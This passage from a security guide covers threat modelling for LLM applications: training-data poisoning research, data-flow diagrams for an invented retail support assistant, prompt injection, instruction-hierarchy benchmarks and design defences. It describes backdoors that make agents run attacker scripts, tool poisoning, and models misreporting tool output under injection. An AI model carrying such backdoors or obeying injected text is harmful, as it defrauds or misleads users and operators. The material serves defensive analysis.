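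The backdoored agent runs a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it, so the attacker can change the script at any time without touching the model again. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which stands in for the name of a targeted company. The attacker doesn't have to place this one, because such paths are already on the victim's machine.

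The study also compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which the agent responds to the trigger with the command. The other was ordinary prose, such as a software change note, that stated the rule as a fact. The prose was much more effective. For the largest model and the path trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. It is also harder to filter because it has no distinctive format.

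| Model size | Success with the path trigger | Success with the rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are all for the prose documents and count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that produced it in 8% of its attempts would score about 93%. The measure is appropriate for modelling an attacker who can wait for many users to hit the trigger, but it overstates how consistently the agent produces the command.

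The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models, and they never produced the command on a set of ordinary terminal requests. A builder who relied on held-out tests would have missed the poisoning and released the models.

Evidence on smaller doses is thin. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison only for the rare-string trigger, with one training run per dose. Success on the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4% when the dose was cut to 2,500 documents. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much text as the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. At the same document length, the 0.1% dose was about half a million documents. A backdoor that takes a harmful action and survives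 post-training therefore seems to need far more than 250 poisoned documents, at least in small models. Nobody has yet tested the more effective path trigger at low doses.

The trend with model size is more worrying, but all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters. It also isn't an independent check on the 2025 result, because Carlini and Rando co-wrote both papers.

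In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found instead that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. They planted the poison in public discussions to make models prefer one entity over another, with no trigger. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the different trend is that ordinary fine-tuning examples affect a model's general preferences but never include a secret trigger, so they don't train the model to unlearn a backdoor. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different training recipes.

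*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, though its experiments measured general damage, not backdoors. A poisoning threshold measured on one model at one point in training may not apply to other models or other points in training.

A threat model should not rate poisoning as unlikely just because an attacker could control only a tiny share of the training data. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches nine in ten, the remaining 250 would be enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that the more practical defence is to check the agent's actions before they run. This could mean isolating the agent from the rest of the system, allowing only listed commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Since clean training data can't be guaranteed, a team should plan these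 controls even if it has no specific reason to suspect its model.

### The Berryville risk analysis

A team that wants a ready-made list of threats for each stage can start with *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), which identifies 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system. It comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group run by the software security specialist Gary McGraw. An architectural risk analysis looks for flaws in a design instead of bugs in its code. BIML notes that some people call this a threat model, and Adam Shostack, reviewing the work in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, saw little value in arguing over the terms.

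The method has four steps:

1. Draw the generic system as nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs.
2. List the risks of each component, and give each risk a label such as "raw:3:storage", for raw data that a team stores insecurely.
3. List controls, some for a particular risk and others for the whole component.
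4. Map a real system onto the nine components and go through the lists.

McGraw and colleagues demonstrate the mapping on Google's neural translation system. The raw data includes Wikipedia articles and news sites, dataset assembly involves pairing sentences in two languages, and the outputs are sentences in the target language.

The analysis is strongest on data, which it describes as the most important part of the system to secure. The first three components account for 28 of the 78 risks, and some are easy to overlook. For example, an attacker who knows how the data filter works can write poisoned data that passes it, and an attacker who influences how the team splits its data can affect both what the model learns and how well it appears to perform. The list also includes design errors that don't involve an attacker, such as a translation system that trains on its own published translations.

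The controls are less developed. The first piece of advice for raw data is "Protect your data sources if you can", and neither poisoning nor malicious labelling has a control of its own. The advice to keep datasets under version control with careful change logs is more useful, because it gives a team an earlier version to roll back to.

Newer evidence has also made some of the advice outdated. McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, but the 2025 experiments suggest counting documents instead. McGraw and colleagues also recommend public evaluation data because it is harder to rig. However, according to BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), publishing benchmarks often contaminates them because the questions end up in training data. Builders probably need both public tests, for comparison with other models, and private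 ones.

Unlike a data-flow diagram, the BIML drawing has only two symbols, one for processes and one for things, so a stranger's website and a company's private test set look the same on it. An analyst still has to add the trust boundaries and work out who controls each input.

### Training a model or calling one

BIML adapted its analysis to language models in January 2024 and found 81 risks. It assigns 23 of them to the black box, the part of the system that only the model's vendor can see. In Decipher's *Q&A*, McGraw explains that four of the nine components are now inside the black box. The vendor has chosen the training data, divided it up and decided when the model was good enough, so customers who buy or rent the model also accept the vendor's decisions about risk.

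Vendors may not know what is in their data either. Dark Reading (2024) reports that developers typically evaluate it only superficially because there is so much of it. In Farrow's interview for USENIX, McGraw argues that regulators should make vendors disclose what goes into a model, much like the ingredients on a can of food. This would help customers compare vendors, but a list of sources would not reveal 250 hostile pages within them.

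A retailer that trains its own model for a customer-support assistant has to handle every stage of the pipeline. That is a lot of work, but the retailer can choose its data sources, keep hashes of its datasets, and retrain without a batch of documents it no longer trusts.

If the retailer downloads a model from a hub and fine-tunes it, it can check the model's signature, require a safe file format and control access to its own records, but it can't inspect the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that clean fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place.

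If the retailer calls a hosted model through the vendor's interface, it never receives the weights, so it can't check their hash or signature. The vendor runs the training pipeline, so the retailer doesn't have to secure one. The retailer can ask how the vendor sourced its data, pin the model version if the vendor allows it, and rerun its own private tests after every update. It can also limit what the assistant may do, which helps even if the model has a backdoor that no test has found.

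Fine-tuning through the vendor's interface brings part of the training pipeline back into the threat model. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and the attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data. A retailer that uploads old support conversations for tuning has to consider who could have written them, even though it never handles the model's weights.

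How the analyst draws the hosted model also determines which threats to check for. The retailer doesn't control the model, so by the usual definition it is an external entity, and the STRIDE-per-element rule calls for checking only spoofing and repudiation. If the analyst draws it as a process across a trust boundary, all six STRIDE classes apply, including tampering, which covers poisoned training data. The retailer can't fix tampering in someone else's pipeline, but its threat model should record that the retailer has accepted the risk or limited the damage in its own application.

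## Data-flow diagrams and asset inventories for LLM applications

A retailer that rents a hosted model has to diagram the application it builds around the model, but it has no training pipeline to diagram. The example used from here on is an invented retailer whose support assistant answers customers' emails. For each email, the assistant retrieves passages from the company's policy documents and past support tickets, looks up the customer's orders and writes a reply. It can issue refunds through a tool, and it keeps short notes about each customer as its memory. The model runs on an outside vendor's computers.

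### The obvious diagram

A first drawing of this system would probably have one circle labelled "support assistant", with arrows connecting it to the customer, the payment company, the vendor's model and four data stores: policy documents, past tickets, orders and notes.

The diagram doesn't show that prompt assembly, inside the circle, joins the email, the documents and the notes into one context window. The email and the returns policy arrive by separate arrows, so they seem to stay separate. The diagram also omits the system prompt, because developers tend to think of it as part of the assistant, and it doesn't show which program holds the key to the payment company's service.

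DFDs had similar problems before LLM applications existed. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, criticised them for leaving out security concepts, details of the data and deployment information.

Published diagrams of LLM applications can also leave system prompts out of their data flows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed a real system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The flows into the processes they analysed carry attachments, emails, authorization data and customer records, but no system prompt. None of the three methods they tried on this system identified system prompt leakage as a threat. ThreatFinderAI, one of the three, lets analysts mark prompts as assets, so the diagram can't fully explain why the threat was missed.

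### Prompt assembly as a separate process

The redrawn diagram of the support assistant splits the circle into six processes, most of which the retailer runs itself.

- External entities: the customer, the support staff and the payment company.
- Processes: email intake, indexing (which prepares documents for search), retrieval (which searches them), prompt assembly, the hosted model, and the tool runner, which carries out the model's tool calls and sends its replies.
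- Data stores: policy documents, past tickets, the retrieval index, the order database, memory, configuration (the system prompt and tool descriptions), the credential store and logs.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Email intake | An email |
| 2 | Email intake | Past tickets | A copy of the email |
| 3 | Support staff | Past tickets | Notes on the case |
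| 4 | Support staff | Policy documents | New and revised policies |
| 5 | Policy documents | Indexing | Text to make searchable |
| 6 | Past tickets | Indexing | Text to make searchable |
| 7 | Indexing | Retrieval index | Passages and their embeddings |
| 8 | Email intake | Retrieval | The email, as a search query |
| 9 | Retrieval index | Retrieval | Matching passages |
| 10 | Retrieval | Prompt assembly | The passages it selected |
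| 11 | Email intake | Prompt assembly | The email |
| 12 | Configuration | Prompt assembly | System prompt, tool descriptions |
| 13 | Memory | Prompt assembly | Notes about the customer |
| 14 | Prompt assembly | Hosted model | The whole context window |
| 15 | Hosted model | Tool runner | A tool call or a finished reply |
| 16 | Credential store | Tool runner | Keys for the order database and payment service |
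| 17 | Order database | Tool runner | Order details |
| 18 | Tool runner | Payment company | A refund request |
| 19 | Payment company | Tool runner | Confirmation |
| 20 | Tool runner | Memory | A new note |
| 21 | Tool runner | Prompt assembly | The result of a tool call |
| 22 | Tool runner | Customer | The reply |
| 23 | Prompt assembly | Logs | A copy of the context window |
| 24 | Tool runner | Logs | A record of each tool call |

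Flows 14, 15 and 21 form the loop that makes the assistant an agent.

The diagram now shows that a customer's words can reach prompt assembly by several routes. They arrive directly in flow 11. They also go into the ticket store and the index, where retrieval may pick them up months later while the assistant is answering someone else. If the model writes a note based on a customer's email, the customer's claims return in flow 13 the next time that customer writes.

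Prompt assembly is ordinary code, and its developers often make security decisions in it without noticing. They decide how to order the pieces, how to label outside text, and what to cut when the prompt exceeds the model's context limit. If a very long email pushes the prompt over that limit and the code trims from the top, it could drop the refund rules in the system prompt. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, calls the prompt assembly pipeline "a first-class security boundary". It reports that many teams see more failures in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries, though it gives no figures.

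### Elements that LLM systems add

Several parts of the redrawn diagram have no close counterpart in older applications, or need a symbol of their own for a new reason.

The system prompt should appear as a data store because anyone who can edit it can change the assistant's behaviour without touching the program. The retrieval index should too, because it is a second copy of the documents. It holds passages and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the passages' meaning and let software find text on the same subject. If an employee deletes a ticket, its text stays in the index until indexing runs again. Memory is unusual because the model's own output fills it.

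Tool descriptions are short texts explaining what each tool does, which the model reads alongside its instructions. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, studied a standard that lets assistants connect to tools on outside servers. The server sends each tool's name and description to the client, the program on the assistant's side, which passes them into the context window. An attacker who controls the server can put instructions in this text, an attack known as tool poisoning. Five of the seven clients in the study had no static validation, meaning that the client didn't check the text before the model read it. The support assistant's tool descriptions are in the configuration store because its developers wrote them. Connecting an outside tool server would add an external entity with a flow into prompt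 assembly.

The diagram should also show the tool runner's credentials as a separate data store. The model doesn't need access to the payment key, but the key works for every customer's order, so the payment company will accept any refund the tool runner requests. The tool runner's code therefore has to check whether the customer should get the refund.

The hosted model appears as a process, so all six STRIDE classes apply to it. The vendor also receives the full context window, including order details and old tickets, on every pass through the loop.

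Logs matter more than usual because the same email can produce different replies on different days. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context so that a team can trace an action back to the input that influenced it. The drawback is that flow 23 makes another copy of all the sensitive data the model reads.

### An inventory of assets

A data-flow diagram (DFD) shows where information moves but not which assets the retailer most wants to protect. Some methods identify those assets before looking for threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, describes a variant of STRIDE called eSTRIDE. Analysts study the assets, add information to the DFD and concentrate on the critical parts of the design, so they shouldn't need to rank the threats afterwards.

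Microsoft's guidance also starts with assets, including user safety, user trust in the system's outputs, the privacy and security of sensitive data, the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data, and the integrity of agent actions and their effects. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter design pattern, adds the correctness of responses. According to the February guidance, teams often under-protect abstract assets like these, although failures involving them do the most lasting damage.

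Intangible assets, such as customers' trust, have no symbol in a DFD because they aren't stored anywhere. An inventory can list them next to the tangible assets. In the last two rows of the table, "write" means "affect".

| Asset | Owner | Who can write to it | Who can read it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Developers | Developers | The vendor; customers, if the model repeats them | Every reply and tool call |
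| Policy documents | Support manager | Support staff | Staff; the vendor; customers, through replies | Correct answers and refund decisions |
| Past tickets | Support manager | Customers, support staff | Staff; the vendor; other customers, if a reply reveals them | The retrieval index |
| Retrieval index | Developers | Anyone who can write a policy or a ticket | Retrieval, and then the same people as above | The passages the model sees |
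| Order database | Sales team | The web shop | The tool runner; the vendor, in part | Order look-ups and refund amounts |
| Memory | Developers | The model, and so customers indirectly | The vendor; the customer concerned, through replies | Later replies to that customer |
| Payment key | Finance team | Finance team | The tool runner | All refunds |
| Hosted model | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Every reply and tool call |
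| Logs | Security team | Prompt assembly, the tool runner | Security team, developers | Investigations and disputes |
| Correct refunds | Finance team | Anyone whose text reaches the context window | Not applicable | The retailer's money |
| Customers' trust in replies | Support manager | Anyone whose text reaches the context window | Not applicable | Whether customers act on what they read |

The column on who can write is the most useful, because it shows that customers can get their own words into four of the retailer's stores: past tickets, the index, memory and the logs. The next column is also surprising, because a ticket that only staff can open may still reach another customer through a reply. The retailer could remove personal details from tickets before indexing them, or let the assistant search only the tickets of the customer it is answering.

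Microsoft also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. The refund tool, for example, should never refund more than the order total or send money to an account that didn't pay for the order. The tool runner can enforce both rules in ordinary code, regardless of the model's output.

### AI bills of materials

A company can inventory the parts it buys or downloads in a machine-readable form such as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a file that lists a program's components. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) calls an SBOM an "ingredients list", which is close to what McGraw wanted regulators to demand from model vendors.

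CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for an AI version of the software bill of materials (SBOM) on May 12, 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which wrote them, describes them as the first G7 guidance on the subject. They add to the general SBOM elements, since an AI system is also software. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, summarises the additions as models, datasets, providers and licences, alongside software components and their dependencies.

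The general elements changed soon afterwards, when CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on July 29, 2026, with the backing of more than a dozen partner agencies. It replaces a US list from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, it also applies to AI software and software as a service, so it should cover the retailer's hosted model.

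The AI guidance is voluntary, so the vendor can refuse if the retailer asks for a bill of materials. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act, so vendors have a reason to cooperate.

Even a complete bill of materials would not replace the asset table. It could list the index and model version the assistant uses, but it would not show that customers' emails end up in the index. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the three methods they tried had explicit elements for supply-chain parts such as third-party machine-learning libraries. For now, an analyst using those methods has to add entries from the bill of materials to the diagram by hand.

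### Do diagrams help analysts?

Drawing 24 flows takes time, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats to a system and asked them to judge which were valid. Students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which programs exchange messages, did not do significantly better when they also had a DFD, though they considered the DFD more useful alongside a sequence diagram. Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a talk on this research, reports that performance with and without the DFD was statistically equivalent, which is a stronger result than a failure to find a difference.

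In a related experiment, Mbaka and Tuma (*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, 2024) planned to give four groups a DFD, the use of GPT-3.5 Turbo, both or neither. Half the threats on the groups' lists were bogus. According to Mbaka's summary of the results, having either aid was no better than having neither, and having both was no better than having one.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite the 98-student study as finding that written descriptions of the case and the threats are sometimes more useful than DFDs. Mbaka's talk attributes a similar finding about perceived usefulness to the four-group experiment. That finding doesn't show that people who relied on written descriptions judged threats more accurately.

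One of the bogus threats is that an attacker without any privileges could submit code to a GitHub repository. Mbaka and Tuma count it as false because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect a branch. A diagram might not help with this task because an analyst has to know about those rules, and a plain DFD would show only the repository and the arrows leading to it.

Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, got a much more favourable result with a different task. They asked 24 master's students factual questions about the code of two applications, such as which services a component connects to and whether those connections use encryption. Each student worked on one application with a DFD and on the other without. The diagrams carried security annotations and links to the relevant lines of code. Students scored an average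 of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagrams and 4.79 without them, a 41% improvement, and took about the same time.

The gain was largest where students would otherwise have needed to know the programming framework. Scores doubled on the question about connections but barely moved on the question of which service handles authorization, probably because the name "auth_server" already indicated the answer. Students were no better overall at pointing to the code that proved their answers. Those who said they used the links for most questions scored 315% higher on this than the others, but they chose to use the links, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

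The two lines of research are compatible. A detailed DFD seems to help people find facts about an unfamiliar system, and a plain one seems to add little when they already have a list of threats to judge. For the support assistant, this favours annotated diagrams with links to the code. But none of the systems in these experiments included a language model, and the participants received finished diagrams, so the results don't measure what a team learns by drawing its own.

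### Keeping the diagram current

An LLM application can change a great deal while its data-flow diagram stays the same. In one week, the retailer's developers might reword the system prompt, switch to a new version of the vendor's model and add a tool that changes delivery addresses. Only the new tool alters the diagram, by adding a flow into the order database. The other two changes affect how existing elements behave, so the team needs to record the version of each element as well as the element itself.

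Microsoft advises teams to analyze the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in design documents. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes starting from design documents and adding monitoring data once the application is running. When a new component appears, a language model would regenerate the threat model, and people would review it at their next session. The paper describes a plan for a tool, and its early test used a single simple application.

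Tools that extract diagrams from code are more developed. Code2DFD, which produced the diagrams in the experiment with 24 students, reads the source code of Java microservice applications and generates an annotated DFD. Each annotation points to the line of code that justifies it, so a team could rerun the program after every change and compare the results. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest extending such tools to read SBOMs and lists of an application's LLM-related dependencies. For the support assistant, such a tool would also have to recognise prompt templates, tool definitions and calls to the vendor.

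Extraction does not capture what a system lacks. Schneider and colleagues consider missing security features the hardest thing to represent in a DFD, because someone has to decide which absences to look for and then prove them. Their students got better at spotting unencrypted connections with the diagrams, but they had been asked to look for them. If the tool runner never checks who placed an order before refunding it, an extracted diagram will show a refund flow that looks normal.

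Reading the code also doesn't show what arrives while the program runs. An outside tool server can change its descriptions without any change to the retailer's code, and a vendor can update a model without changing its name. The retailer can pin the model version and keep the system prompt under version control. It can also store a hash of every tool description, refuse any description that no longer matches, and review the threat model before accepting a new description.

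## Trust boundaries inside and around the context window

In the support assistant's diagram, text from every source flows into prompt assembly. An analyst can draw a trust boundary across each arrow into that process, but these boundaries no longer separate trusted from untrusted text once it is in the context window.

### Why the usual boundary fails

A trust boundary is useful because code can check what crosses it. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, drew eight boundaries in a healthcare system built around a language model. They treated flows that crossed a boundary as potential attack paths and assumed that flows inside one were secure. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary programs, but less so for a context window, which puts untrusted text and the developer's instructions inside the same boundary.

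The distinction between them disappears in steps:

1. Prompt assembly receives each piece of text separately, so at this point the code knows where every piece came from.
2. It joins the pieces into one sequence. Special tokens mark which parts are the system message, the user's message and the output of tools.
3. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence. The markers are tokens too, and they influence the output only as far as training has taught the model to use them.
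4. The output carries no record of which text caused it. A refund request that follows from the returns policy looks the same as one that follows from a sentence in the email.
5. The tool runner carries out the request with its own payment key.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its author, David C, calls comparing the two dangerous because SQL injection has a complete fix, while prompt injection may never have one, and he worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect a similar cure. Vassilev and colleagues, who drew the same comparison, also noted this difference.

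David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so a team can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. His claim that a full fix may never come is a judgement about current models and has not been proved for all possible ones.

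### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers have tried to restore the lost distinction through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that a model should rank its instructions by source, with system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones, such as a customer's request for a reply in Spanish, and ignore one that conflicts with them.

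Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of generated examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked text. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of training. The model also refused harmless requests that resembled attacks more often, and they expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

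The ranking doesn't fit the support assistant very well. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing hierarchies tie an instruction's privilege to a fixed role label. If the retailer's code passes the customer's email as the user message and the returns policy as tool output, the email outranks the policy. A model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly would then follow the email wherever the two conflict, unless the system prompt repeats the policy.

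Models also differ greatly in how well they follow the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. When a user's request conflicted with the system message, models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, they kept to the user's task only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of the conflicting instructions from tools, GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2% and Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%.

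The average hides a large difference between attacks. Models were fairly good at refusing unauthorised actions, such as closing other people's support tickets (94.0%), but much worse when the planted text asked them to misreport what a tool had returned (45.4%). A retailer's support assistant may therefore be more likely to tell a customer something false than to make a forbidden tool call. A team that tests only for forbidden tool calls will miss these false answers.

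Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning about injected instructions raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed near 5%, so a team can't assume a warning that works with one model will work with another.

Developers' own figures are also improving. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training dataset called IH-Challenge. Fine-tuning GPT-5-Mini on it raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the model got the maximum score on an internal test of injections against agents. That test was static, meaning the attacks did not adapt to the defence. McCauley and colleagues also built their attacks from templates, so a perfect score shows that the templates failed but is weak evidence of robustness against an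 attacker who keeps trying new wording.

Defences have done much worse in adaptive tests, in which the attacker studies the defence and adjusts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompting, extra training and filters. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

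Even without adapting, an attacker can repeat the attempt. If a defence stops 98% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so looking for suspicious phrases is not enough.

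### The least-trusted-input rule

If training gives only a tendency, a threat model needs an assumption that holds when the tendency fails. The usual one is that a model's output deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in its context window:

trust(output) = min trust(inputs)

The security consultancy NCC Group derived the rule from testing clients' applications. Its *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* illustrates the rule with a model that reads a developer's prompt, a user's question and public product reviews. Anyone can write a review, so the team should treat the model's output as if a reviewer had written it. David C passes on a version from a discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's.

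*Causality Laundering* (2026) gives a formal version with five levels, from most to least trusted: system instructions, user input, trusted tool output, untrusted tool output and tool descriptions. Data from several sources takes the level of the least trusted one. Tool descriptions come last because an outside server may supply them. Each team has to work out its own order. In the support assistant, for example, tool descriptions belong at the top, next to the system prompt, because the retailer's developers wrote them.

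Suppose the retailer uses three levels: developers, staff and customers. Customers may see their own orders and get refunds for items they have sent back. Only staff may grant a refund without a return. A customer now writes, falsely, that someone on the phone promised them a refund without a return.

| Turn | What enters the context | Lowest trust | What the model produces | What the tool runner should do |
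|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, returns policy, the email | Customer | A request to look up the order | Allow it if the order belongs to the sender |
| 2 | Order details | Customer | A refund request without a return | Refuse it |
| 3 | The refusal | Customer | A reply, and a note that staff promised a refund without a return | Send the reply and save the note with the label "customer" |

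The order details in turn 2 come from the retailer's own database, but they don't make the output more trustworthy, because the email is still in the context window and can influence every later tool call.

A month later, the retailer lets support staff give the assistant instructions too. An employee asks it to settle the customer's open refund. The context now contains the system prompt, the policy, the employee's request and the saved note, but not the original email. If the tool runner rates the note by where it is stored, it will treat it as the retailer's own record. Everything in the context then seems to come from staff or developers, and the refund goes through. If the note kept its label, the lowest trust level in the context is still "customer", so the tool runner asks the employee to confirm the promise. The employee can then check the phone records, which is a legitimate way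 to raise the trust of a claim, whereas having the model summarise the claim is not.

NCC Group describes the same effect within a single conversation. A hostile review can cause a model to write a harmful instruction into its own summary, and the summary stays in the conversation history.

The rule becomes more restrictive when the sources are different customers, because neither is more trusted than the other. If retrieval adds a passage from another customer's old ticket, the model should be able to do only what both customers may do. In the conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, NCC Group security tester Brauchler (2025) calls this "trust intersection". Neither customer may see the other's orders, so the assistant can no longer look up any orders. To avoid this, the retailer could stop retrieving raw tickets, or have staff write approved summaries of common cases.

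### Where code can enforce a boundary

Ordinary code handles the text that enters the context window and the output that the model produces. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this code in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer. The paper applies STRIDE to OpenClaw's trust boundaries and derives five checkpoints, each with a yes-or-no question. Code can reliably answer most of these questions, such as whether a file operation stays inside its permitted folder. It can't reliably answer "Is this text safe to place in trusted instructions?" because harmful instructions have no fixed form. It can, however, check who wrote the text and offer the model fewer tools as a result.

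The support assistant has four places for such checks.

| Place | What code can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before prompt assembly | The source of each text, and which tools to offer with it | Withhold the order look-up when the context includes another customer's ticket |
| At the tool call | Who is asking, for which order and how much | Refund only a verified sender's own order, up to the amount paid |
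| At the memory write | The lowest trust in the context, and the format of the note | Save an order number and a reason from a fixed list, with a trust label |
| Where the reply is sent | The recipient, and any links, images or personal details | Send order details only to the address on the account, and remove unknown links |

The last check matters even if the assistant never makes a forbidden tool call, because a reply can leak information. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every such attack as pairing a source the attacker can influence with a "dangerous sink", a place where output does harm. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

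Brauchler turns the same pairing into a table for threat modeling. The analyst lists the model's data sources along one side and the consumers of its output, or sinks, along the other, then looks for sources an attacker can write to that lead to a sink the attacker wants to reach. For the retailer, the email and the refund tool are one such pair, and an old ticket and another customer's reply are another. Brauchler also suggests replacing each model in the diagram with an attacker and asking what that attacker could do, which an analyst can answer without knowing any injection techniques.

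For the check at the tool call, NCC Group recommends that the model never supply a customer's identity. The surrounding code should take the identity from the authenticated session and pass it to the same access checks that protect the rest of the application. If developers instead write a separate check for each tool, they may forget one, and that tool will accept every call. The support assistant's email intake has to establish who the sender is, since an email comes with no login session.

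The code at these checkpoints can be faulty too. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw alone. On the 217 they held out for testing, two standard code scanners caught 21.7% and 13.8% of the flaws. With rules written for agents, the same scanners caught 66.8% and 75.1%. The rules also produced many false alarms on live code, so someone still has to review the results.

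Some teams have a person approve tool calls as a final check. Huang and colleagues found that two of the clients they tested showed the full details of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values, so a harmful one could go unseen. People who approve many requests also stop reading them. The code should generate the approval message from the actual tool call, because a model that writes its own request could describe a harmless action and carry out a different one.

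### Moving the decision out of the model

A simpler approach is to avoid dangerous combinations of capabilities. In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft.

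Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval. Changing state includes issuing refunds, so the rule also covers attacks that steal no data. The support assistant has all three properties and must read emails, so the retailer could remove its access to orders or have staff approve its refunds and replies. The rule is easy to apply to a diagram but rather coarse, because an agent with only untrusted inputs and the power to change state can still do damage, for instance by deleting data.

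Another approach, the "dual LLM" pattern Willison proposed in 2023, keeps all the capabilities but splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them, and the privileged model sees only a placeholder for the quarantined model's output.

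This protects the choice of actions, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an attacker may still be able to change the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. For example, if a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in a colleague's message, a hostile message can supply the wrong address even though the plan is correct.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, addresses this problem. It works as follows:

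1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
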